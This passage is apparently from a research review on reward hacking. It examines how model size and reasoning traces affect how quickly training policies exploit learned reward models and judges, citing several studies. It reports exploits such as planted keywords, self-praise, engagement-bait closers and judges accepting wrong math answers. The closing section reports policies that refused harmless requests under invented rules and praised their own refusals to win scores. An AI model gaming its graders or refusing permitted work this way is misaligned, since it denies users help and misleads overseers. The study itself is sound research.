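A policy can also select among drafts while thinking, as in the example of one that compares 16 drafts in its trace. If it submits the best of the 16 by the reward model's own criterion, keeping the best of 9 submitted answers amounts to keeping the best of 144 drafts. On the imaginary curve where gold reward peaks at the best of 147 answers, the peak would then come at a measured divergence of only 1.3 nats instead of 4. If the policy selects drafts by quality, its answers start out better but have not already been selected for the reward model's errors. The 6B policy's peak did not move, so its extra parameters apparently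 did not have the same effect as selecting by the reward model's criterion. This does not rule out such an effect in a policy that can write and reject drafts.

Two policy sizes are also weak evidence about the effect of size. They differ by a factor of five and both belong to the GPT-3 family. A flat result between them could mean that size has no effect, that its effect is too gradual to detect from two points, or that an effect appears only past a threshold above 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues list the question among those needing more work. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), in a summary of earlier work on how risks change with scale, lists the finding as weak dependence on policy size across two sizes.

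### Sudden exploitation under hand-written rewards

A threshold is plausible because Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found several in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy, varying their parameter counts by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those the fall was sudden.

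In one of the traffic simulations, the agent controls cars that are joining a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which an engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the highway outnumber those on the ramp, but the commuters on the ramp never arrived.

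Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways, each in one task. In the Atari game, more training steps raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, then lowered the true reward. Finer control over a car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. More accurate information about infections had the same effect, but milder. They define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. By that definition, thinking adds optimization power whenever it lets a model use a strategy that the network could not carry out directly.

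Their result conflicts with the flat one less than it seems to, because Pan and colleagues compared the rewards that trained agents ended up with, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. The flaws also differ in kind. Stopping every car on the ramp is a single coherent strategy, which an agent either finds or doesn't. A small learned reward model probably has so many errors that even a weak policy runs into some of them immediately, which leaves less for a stronger policy to discover. As reward models improve and the easy errors disappear, the remaining errors may be more like the one in the traffic task, and planning would then matter more.

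Greater capability did not always hurt, even with hand-written rewards. One Atari proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earned them more points, the true reward. *SpecBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming when it compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all models did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones. The paper's explanation is that stronger models were better at inferring what the program was supposed to do. These agents faced tests rather than a learned reward model, but the same ability could help a thinking policy work out what a user wants.

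### Smaller models lean more on length

Results for learned preferences can also contradict the larger-is-worse pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, with β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) serving as an implicit reward. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with ones written by people.

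Performance rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting points, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described this pattern well. Under the same settings, the smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and deteriorated almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to deteriorate, and with one of the three methods it hardly did.

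Rafailov and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in implicit reward was explained by answer length. Length explained much more for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and it explained more when the training settings kept a model close to its starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

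This design cannot isolate the effect of a stronger policy on a fixed reward model, because the policy is its own reward model. Enlarging the model improves both the policy and the reward model, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize. The finding about length is still relevant to which exploits a thinking policy might use. If more capable models rely less on length, an evaluation that checks only for padding could make them look safe. Even with length regularization, the model in these experiments still got worse at high KL divergence.

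### How much a fixed set of comparisons can support

A stronger optimizer gains little if the reward model contains little information. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on this gain. In the paper's model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. The training data consist of M comparisons involving at most 2M different answers, and each answer has probability p of being relevant to the prompt. The policy may move at most K nats from its starting point.

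Two limits follow. A policy that moves K nats can raise its average gold reward by at most σ√(2K). Separately, the comparisons contain information only about the answers that appear in them, so using them can be no better than picking the best relevant one. The best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N), and about 2pM of the compared answers are relevant. Together these give

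gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and policy comes within a constant factor of this limit, so the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K).

If σ is 1, p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7 and the gain cannot exceed 4.2, however far the policy moves. A policy that moves 20 nats has the same limit as one that moves 8.7. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the limit only to 4.7.

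In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on subsets as small as 600 pairs. Each proxy then selected the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and the highest average gold reward at any n was recorded as the peak. For the 0.6B proxy, a curve in √log M, where M is the number of training pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the two larger proxies. The experiments therefore support the claim that the peak grows very slowly with data more firmly than they support the square root. Reweighting the answers by an exponential of their proxy reward gave much the same fits as best-of-n.

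M is fixed when a thinking policy is trained against a finished reward model. If thinking makes the policy a more efficient optimizer, it reaches the ceiling sooner, and the developer should stop training sooner. Further optimization can still raise the proxy reward. In the theory, the gold reward levels off if the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, because the two rewards then agree on average for every policy. A decline like the one in real experiments must come from reward models that fit their data less perfectly than this.

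The limit assumes that the starting policy has no information about which answers are good. A thinking policy that can check a calculation or detect a contradiction has some, and can use it to raise its gold reward without any comparisons. The law restricts only what a policy can learn from the reward model. Aouad and colleagues selected among answers from a fixed model and trained no policies, so their experiments cannot show whether a stronger learner finds errors that selection would miss.

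### Recent training runs with policies of different sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write short stories. Each policy wrote two stories per prompt, a fixed 4-billion-parameter judge chose between them, and the policy was trained on these choices with DPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings. The policies had thinking switched off.

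With a reasoning judge, the gold ratings of the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps, while the 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. This looks like the faster overoptimization in larger policies that Gao and colleagues expected but did not find. The 8B policy's gold rating also rose the highest before it declined. With a judge of the same size that did not reason before its verdict, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings.

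The timing is uncertain because each curve comes from one training run and the ratings are noisy. In a related run with an untrained judge, the gold rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps. Raychev and colleagues measured progress in training steps, and their records of KL divergence are too incomplete for a comparison at equal KL. A larger policy may have learned everything faster, including good habits. The researchers say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their curves do not identify the cause.

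In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran a smaller experiment with more repetitions and got mixed results. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a fixed language model that judged whether the solution was right and saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. The strongest judge accepted one solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

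Wang took the wrong answers that a judge had rejected before training and measured what share of them the judge later accepted. The table gives the average number of steps until this share reached 30%, and the share in steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Steps to 30%, 0.5B policy | Steps to 30%, 1.5B policy | Later share, 0.5B policy | Later share, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 98% | 97% |
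| Qwen2.5, 3B | 17 | 23 | 82% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19 | 34 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 49 | 45 | 37% | 41% |

The larger policy was slower to fool both 3B judges, and there was little difference with the 7B judge. When the threshold is raised to 50%, the larger policy fooled the 7B judge in about half as many steps as the smaller one. But these runs settled just below 50%, and several never reached it. The judge mattered more than the policy. Across twelve combinations, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end.

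The policies' accuracy on new problems barely rose before it stalled or fell, so these runs do not show overoptimization in the usual sense. The smaller policy gained little even when Wang rewarded correct answers directly. The policies wrote out their working, but they were not thinking policies, because the judge read the working as part of the solution. They could therefore raise their reward by making the working look convincing, which a policy with an unscored trace cannot do.

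A comparison between policies may be unfair even if they all train on the same reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that different language models reach their highest true reward with different reward models. Training is faster when a policy's answers receive widely varying scores, and this spread depends on both the policy and the reward model. If thinking makes all of a policy's answers good, their scores may be so close that the policy is slow to learn anything from the reward model, including its errors. A policy whose traces lead to very different answers would receive a wider spread of scores and could learn faster.

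## Training runs with and without thinking against the same reward model

In the paired runs by Bhaskar and colleagues, the thinking policy adopted a planted exploit about 30 steps sooner than the non-thinking one, although both ended up using it in nearly every answer. In their other results, the thinking policies gave better answers by most measures but often declined more on skills that the reward model judges badly.

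### The paired runs

The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in a base version (pretrained only) and a version tuned to follow instructions. These models do not write a separate reasoning trace by default, so Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned each one on about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had prompted to write a plan for every answer. The thinking policy learned from the plans and the answers, and the non-thinking policy learned from the answers alone.

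Each pair trained on about 7,500 prompts, mostly from real conversations with a chatbot. Each GRPO step used 64 prompts with eight answers each, so one pass through the data took about 120 steps. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.001 and hardly restrained either policy. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model, scored only the answers. When the researchers let it score the thinking trace as well, one policy's average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

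All the thinking policies trained with GRPO finished ahead of the non-thinking ones on chat, measured as the average of three benchmarks on which a language model compares answers with a reference. The table of the thinking policy's lead in points shows that some of that lead existed before any training against the reward model.

| Starting model | Lead before GRPO | Lead after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
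| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no fine-tuning | −0.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no fine-tuning | −1.0 | 5.5 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because both policies started from the same weights and differed only in whether the prompt asked for a plan. They started with equal scores, and the thinking policy gained more from the same reward model. In the first two rows, the non-thinking policy started behind but gained more and narrowed the gap. Thinking therefore did not always make a policy gain more from the reward model, even on the benchmarks that favor thinking.

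### The planted word

To test for exploitation, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the runs on the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with one change. They added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, to the reward of any answer containing the word "absolutely". The word has almost nothing to do with quality, so using it to get the bonus is an exploit. The table gives the share of sampled answers that contained the word.

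| Training step | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

They conclude that thinking models appear to exploit a hackable reward sooner, and that both kinds end up close to the maximum.

Thinking seems to have brought the exploit forward rather than made it spread faster, though this is a rough estimate from the percentages and is not in the paper. The thinking policy went from 15% to 96% between steps 40 and 70, and the non-thinking policy went from 19% to 95% between steps 70 and 100, so both took about 30 steps.

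The comparison is more exact in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because a share that spreads under steady pressure follows an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line on this scale. The thinking policy's log-odds rose from −1.73 to 3.18, or 0.16 per step, and the non-thinking policy's rose from −1.45 to 2.94, or 0.15 per step. If the log-odds rose linearly, the thinking policy reached 50% at about step 51 and the non-thinking policy at about step 80. Thinking seems to have made the spread start about 29 steps earlier but barely changed its speed.

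With only four measurements per run, the timing is uncertain. The thinking policy could have jumped to 96% by step 50 and stayed there, in which case its spread was much faster than estimated. The delay between the two policies could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 60 steps. There was also only one run of each kind, and in the *SimHack* programming experiments, onset varied even between runs with identical settings.

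The difference in onset is still surprising, because the thinking policy used the word less often at the start. With 512 answers per step, the thinking policy's 1% is about five answers and the non-thinking policy's 3% is about 15. Neither policy had to discover a rare exploit, and the non-thinking policy had three times as many examples to learn from. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give a reason to expect the number of early examples to matter. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against language-model judges that wrongly accept certain empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each type of empty answer, they calculated its exposure by multiplying how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it.

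In the main experiment, 12 runs led to exploitation, and in all 12 the first loophole to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the correct loophole in only six. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling the exposure cut the time by about half.

Every answer with "absolutely" earned the bonus, so exposure to the bonus depends only on how often each policy used the word at the start. By that rule, the non-thinking policy should have reached 50% in about a third of the time the thinking policy took, but it took about 1.6 times as long. The expected ratio is uncertain because the rule comes from a single small policy with right-or-wrong rewards, and the shares of 1% and 3% are rounded. But a higher starting frequency clearly does not explain the thinking policy's earlier onset.

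Another possible explanation is the size of the reward signal. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded answer in its group and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. A fixed bonus likewise produces a larger advantage when the other answers in the group have similar scores. If ordinary scores in a group had a standard deviation of 5 points for the thinking policy and 10 for the non-thinking policy, the bonus of 6.81 would be worth about 1.4 standard deviations for the first and 0.7 for the second. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report these standard deviations. Their description of GRPO also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and this explanation fails if their training did not include that step.

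The policy might instead have learned to write a general instruction in its trace, such as to sound emphatic, and applied it to every prompt. This is one way thinking might help in theory, but the paper does not describe the traces from these runs. The test also cannot separate the effect of thinking from that of the different fine-tuning the two policies received beforehand. A general advantage in learning speed is a less likely explanation, since in the ordinary runs from these checkpoints the thinking policy gained 23.9 points on chat and the non-thinking policy gained 25.0. Those gains were measured at the end of training, though, so the thinking policy could still have been ahead at step 40.

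The test supports the first of the four meanings of "better at exploiting", which is needing fewer training steps. Both policies ended with the same gap from the bonus, about 6.5 points per answer, and the researchers do not report KL divergence. The test also provides little evidence about finding errors inside a reward model, because the researchers added the bonus from outside as a simple rule. A policy that picks up an obvious cue sooner may have no advantage when an exploit is obscure.

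### Different habits in ordinary training

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for exploits they had not planted. They counted four features in answers from the two ordinary policies trained with GRPO from Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts from the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench. The table gives the change between the start and end of GRPO training. An engagement-bait closer is a final line that invites another message, such as an offer to suggest more ideas. Self-praise is a phrase such as "Here is a comprehensive response".

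| Feature | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Length, in words | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per answer | +6.83 | +3.10 |
| Share with an engagement-bait closer | +0.176 | +0.232 |
| Share with self-praise | +0.114 | +0.217 |

Response length, the best-known exploit, grew by the same amount with and without thinking. The non-thinking policy added more than twice as many bullet points as the thinking policy, while self-praise rose by 22 percentage points with thinking and by 11 without. Bhaskar and colleagues interpret this as a difference in the kind of exploit, with non-thinking policies exploiting surface features and thinking policies turning to subtler behavior.

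The last two differences, 10.3 percentage points in self-praise and 5.6 in engagement bait, are probably too large to be explained by the sampling of prompts. The two benchmarks have 1,829 prompts in total. If the four rates behind each difference are independent and have the largest possible sampling variance, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which may be larger and could be measured only by repeating the runs.

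It is less certain whether these features are exploits. The researchers did not test how the reward model scores an answer with and without each one. Bullet points can help a reader, and an offer to continue is sometimes useful. Self-praise is the clearest case because it adds nothing to an answer, but it is also easy to spot, so the word "subtle" fits engagement bait better.

Fewer bullet points may also be a benefit of planning. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a policy revise its presentation before it answers and avoid common faults such as needless lists. A policy that plans for a reader could also write more friendly closing lines.

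### Losses where the reward model judges badly

The paired runs have no gold reward curve, but the IFEval benchmark partly substitutes for one. It has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Neither kind of policy did well on it, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the reward model, because it does not reliably detect whether an answer follows such instructions. IFEval therefore measures a part of quality that the reward model largely misses. The table compares the change in IFEval scores during GRPO training with the change in chat scores.

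| Starting model, fine-tuned | IFEval, without thinking | IFEval, with thinking | Chat, without thinking | Chat, with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −13.7 | −19.6 | +25.0 | +23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −8.2 | −9.6 | +19.0 | +15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −9.6 | −15.2 | +17.3 | +24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.4 | −6.3 | +14.7 | +18.1 |

The thinking policy lost more in all four pairs. It also lost more in all four pairs trained with PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, and in three of the four trained with DPO. This is the strongest sign among the benchmark results that thinking worsens the side effects of an imperfect reward.

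The thinking policies' larger drop on IFEval may also have a cause other than exploitation. They all scored higher than their non-thinking counterparts before this training, by between 1.5 and 9.8 points, so their scores had further to fall. After GRPO, the thinking policy scored clearly higher in one pair, clearly lower in two and about the same in the fourth. IFBench, a second benchmark of checkable instructions, showed no consistent difference. A policy can also lose a skill that training doesn't reward without exploiting the reward model.

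Changing the reward model is more informative because it varies the quality of the proxy. Bhaskar and colleagues retrained the Llama-3.1-8B pair against a newer version of Skywork, which is generally stronger, and against ArmoRM, which is weaker. The table gives changes from the start of GRPO training. MMLU-Redux is a test of general knowledge.

| Reward model | Thinking | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | Creative writing | MMLU-Redux |
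|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 | No | +21.0 | +43.2 | +7.0 | −4.1 |
| Skywork V2 | Yes | +23.5 | +42.5 | +5.3 | −13.4 |
| Skywork V1 | No | +19.9 | +43.8 | +9.0 | +1.5 |
| Skywork V1 | Yes | +22.6 | +39.7 | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| ArmoRM | No | +4.1 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −0.8 |
| ArmoRM | Yes | +13.6 | −4.3 | −11.8 | −6.5 |

With ArmoRM, the thinking policy lost about three times as much on creative writing as the non-thinking policy, and far more on general knowledge. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 13.6 points while its WildBench score fell by 4.3. A language model judges both benchmarks, but on WildBench it follows a checklist written for each prompt, which Bhaskar and colleagues consider less open to reward hacking. A rise on AlpacaEval 2 with a fall on WildBench is therefore what we would expect if the policy were exploiting the reward model. The thinking policy still finished ahead on WildBench,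 at −5.9 against −10.2, because it had started nine points ahead.

However, the largest loss on MMLU-Redux came with the strongest reward model, again in the thinking policy. This conflicts with the researchers' summary that a strong reward model can maintain performance outside chat. The 120 training steps probably did not erase so much knowledge, so part of the drop may come from changes in how the policy presents its answers. Each row is also a single run. In the pair trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, thinking led to larger gains on both WildBench and AlpacaEval 2, so the split between the two tests does not hold for every starting model.

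### How much of the improvement is real

Most of the chat scores come from language models, which may share the reward model's preferences, so Bhaskar and colleagues had human raters compare answers blind. The raters ranked answers to 50 WildBench prompts from the thinking policy, the non-thinking policy and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model nearly nine times as large. They preferred the thinking policy to the non-thinking one in 62% of cases and to the larger model in 60%.

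This suggests that part of the gain is real, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for 31 out of 50 is about 48% to 74%, which includes an even split. Human raters can also be swayed by a confident tone or a friendly closing question. The two trained policies did not differ significantly in length, so the raters were probably not rewarding padding.

A second experiment varied the length of the trained thinking policy's traces. The researchers shortened traces by closing them at 127 tokens. To lengthen them, whenever a trace ended before 513 tokens, they appended a sentence that told the policy to re-analyze its plan.

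| Thinking tokens | Chat average | Creative writing | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 128 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 37.0 |
| About 260 (unconstrained) | 35.4 | 80.9 | 42.1 |
| Over 512 | 37.5 | 82.7 | 43.2 |

When its thinking was cut short, the thinking policy scored lower on chat than the non-thinking policy, which scored 32.1, so its answers depend on its reasoning trace. On creative writing, the non-thinking policy scored 84.2, higher than the thinking policy at any thinking budget.

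The experiment does not show whether longer thinking also produces more exploitation, because the researchers did not count self-praise or the other features at each budget. They could easily do so. They could also cut short the traces of the policy trained on the planted word. If the share of answers with "absolutely" fell sharply, the exploit would depend on the trace. If it stayed at 96%, the policy would be using the word without relying on the trace, and thinking would have mattered only while it was learning the habit.

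The traces in these runs are also short, at about 260 tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on hard problems, which gives them far more room to draft and compare answers.

### An earlier comparison over four rounds

*Thinking LLMs* (2024) used much the same design a year earlier. Its method, thought preference optimization, prompts Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write its thoughts and then an answer. The model produces eight outputs for each instruction, and a judge that is given only the answers picks the best and worst. Those two outputs, including their thoughts, become a training pair for DPO. The researchers repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new instructions in each. They used exactly the same procedure to train a policy that answered directly, without writing thoughts first.

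Before training, prompting the model to think lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.9% to 17.3%. After training, the best thinking policy reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for the best policy that answered directly. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the best scores were 37.3% with thinking and 33.2% without.

Training went differently in one configuration. It used synthetic instructions, and its judge was the Self-Taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter language model that compares two answers at a time.

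| Round | AlpacaEval 2, direct | AlpacaEval 2, thinking | Arena-Hard, direct | Arena-Hard, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.9 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 34.8 | 32.0 | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 32.5 | 30.6 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 47.6 | 33.1 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 24.3 |

On Arena-Hard, the thinking policy peaked in round 2 and then lost more than a third of its gain, while the direct policy held steady. If we treat Arena-Hard as the gold reward, this looks like overoptimization that happened only with thinking, but if we use AlpacaEval 2 instead, the thinking policy simply did better. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, so the choice of judge doesn't explain why their results differ.

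The decline may have had little to do with exploitation. *Thinking LLMs* describes policies that learned to draft and evaluate repeatedly, and sometimes got lost and gave a wrong answer or none. That failure would show up most on difficult requests. The decline was also smaller with ArmoRM as the judge. On the same synthetic instructions, the thinking policy fell from 32.8% to 30.1% in the last round and the direct policy from 31.1% to 30.4%. With human-written instructions and a prompt that asked for a draft and an evaluation of it, the thinking policy was still improving in round 4.

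The researchers also trained the policies with and without thinking against a reward model score corrected for length. Without this correction, answers from the policy without thinking grew by about 15% in a single round, so the researchers put length and score on a common scale and subtracted a multiple of each answer's length from its score. This suppressed the easiest exploit, writing longer answers, so the runs don't show whether thinking would have changed how fast answers grew.

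The thoughts became shorter during training, although the reward model scored only the answers. With a general prompt for thoughts, they shrank by 61%, from 815 characters to 314, or a few sentences. In one of the runs by Bhaskar and colleagues that began without fine-tuning, the thoughts grew longer. Training on answers alone therefore does not consistently shorten or lengthen thoughts, and the amount of thinking in a thinking run can change considerably before the run ends.

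### Does the starting policy's variety matter?

Thinking and non-thinking policies may also differ in how varied their answers are before training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that less varied policies are easier to push into exploiting a reward model. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, which controls how close a policy stays to its reference model. They then trained each resulting model on the average score from three small reward models, while tracking its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

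To measure damage, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive gaps over the run. The totals were 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. They suggest that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, which leaves fewer ways to improve the answers during training, so the policy learns to exploit the reward models' errors instead.

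Their measurements do not support that explanation. The three starting policies had nearly identical entropies, between about 0.81 and 0.82. The derivation in the appendix shows entropy rising with β, the opposite of what it is supposed to prove. In the second stage, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy also grew with β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points.

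The damage totals are also doubtful. The gap was negative for most of training and reached about −3 million at the lowest β. Dividing by a starting value near zero produces numbers of that size. If the policy solved none of the problems in the first test, the formula would divide by a constant of about 0.0000001, and a later accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. The totals include only positive gaps, so these large negative gaps count as no damage. Three values would also fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six.

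Sahoo and colleagues had no non-thinking policy, so even with better measurements their experiment could not show whether thinking makes a difference. Their idea is worth testing in paired runs with and without thinking. A thinking policy's answers vary both because its traces differ and because one trace can lead to several answers, and either source of variety could change how quickly training finds an exploit. Nobody has measured these sources of variety in the pairs where thinking sped up exploitation of the planted word.

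### Keeping the two kinds of policy apart

A comparison also depends on the non-thinking policy staying non-thinking. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, which can run with thinking on or off. Even with thinking switched off, rewarding correct answers moved the model's internal activity towards its thinking mode. The shift appeared after a single GRPO update, and reinforcing correct answers and penalizing wrong ones each contributed to it.

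That reward came from checking answers, and a learned reward model for chat may not have the same effect. If it does, a policy labeled non-thinking could gradually start to reason inside its answers, where the reward model would score the reasoning too. The two policies would grow more alike, and a real effect of thinking would look smaller than it is. *Thinking LLMs* acknowledges a related problem with its direct policy, which could still reason step by step in its answers because of its earlier training.

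Longer thinking can also destabilize training. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared two prompts for agents that look up information before answering, with a reward based on matching a known answer. Under the prompt that encouraged more reasoning, the policy came to associate more thinking blocks with higher reward and kept adding them until its reasoning grew out of control and its performance fell. The other prompt kept reasoning short and training more stable. In a run against a learned reward model, researchers who tracked only the gold reward could mistake a collapse like this for overoptimization.

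### What a decisive comparison would measure

The main gap is a curve of proxy and gold reward for each policy, measured often enough to locate the peak. Raychev and colleagues have most of what is needed, since they measured gold reward for their story-writing policies every 10 steps, but only with thinking off. Their Qwen3 models can answer with or without thinking, so repeating a run with thinking on would give two curves from the same weights. People would also have to rate stories from near each peak to check the gold model. It agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but that may not hold for stories from a heavily optimized policy.

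Each policy would need several runs. If onset varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 15 steps, a single pair of runs could not distinguish a 30-step difference from chance. Five runs of each kind could, because the average difference would have a standard error of about 9.5 steps.

Planted exploits would be more informative if both policies produced them equally often at the start. Lyu and colleagues controlled the starting rate by mixing chosen amounts of each loophole into the fine-tuning data, and the same method would work for a thinking and a non-thinking policy. Some exploits should need only a single word and others several coordinated steps, since planning should help most with the multi-step ones. Researchers would also record how widely scores vary within each group of answers, to see whether the bonus carried the same weight for both policies.

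If the thinking policy earned a lower gold reward than the non-thinking policy at the same proxy reward, that would mean it exploits the reward model more. Thinking traces do not distort this comparison. Repeating the runs with limits of a few hundred and a few thousand thinking tokens would show whether the gap in gold reward grows with the amount of thinking.

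## Training against judges that think

Developers can also give the grader extra time to think. A reasoning judge should be harder to exploit because it should catch errors that an ordinary reward model misses. In the main test of this idea, policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually scored worse on the gold standard, while the scores of policies trained against the better reasoning judges kept rising. But these policies had learned to exploit the gold standard too, and they did so without thinking before they answered.

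### How a judge learns to reason

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to train a judge that reasons. The researchers had an existing reasoning model compare two answers several times, kept the longest line of reasoning that reached the right verdict, and trained a non-reasoning model to imitate it. They then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts, partly to trim redundant steps. After training on only 6,000 examples, this judge beat both an ordinary reward model and a judge that combined several short explanations by 8% on RM-Bench, a demanding test of reward models.

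Hong and colleagues say that judges which explain their verdicts are more robust than ordinary reward models, but a higher benchmark score does not establish that they are harder for a policy to exploit. One version of the method could add a weakness. When the judge only names the better answer, they divide the reward by the length of the judge's reasoning, because long reasoning often means a close call. An answer that wins after short reasoning therefore earns more than one that wins after long reasoning, and a policy could exploit this by making its answers look obviously better.

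### Non-reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of judge in actual training runs. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human raters. This gold judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on up to about 164,000 examples to predict those scores.

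The non-reasoning judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning and scores, and were then trained with GRPO to match the scores more closely. GRPO mainly reduced the share of malformed judgments, from 5–10% to under 1%.

Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were trained against these judges on general user requests for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. All three were versions that answer without thinking. At intervals, the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

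Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely overoptimized. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges generally delayed this decline and raised the peak gold score, much as larger reward models did in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the 14B judge, and neither worked. They added a KL penalty at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1. In separate runs, the gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14B judge used these criteria both in its own training and when scoring the policies.

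### A late rise in gold reward

Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also came close to the maximum proxy reward, but their gold reward kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. On a graph, the policies would appear to have learned to give excellent answers.

Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4B judge. Every one refused a harmless request, cited invented rules that forbade it, and added text praising the refusal as correct. The gold judge rewarded these answers even though it was instructed to treat answers crafted to win a high score as very poor. Rewriting the instructions to target this strategy did not help.

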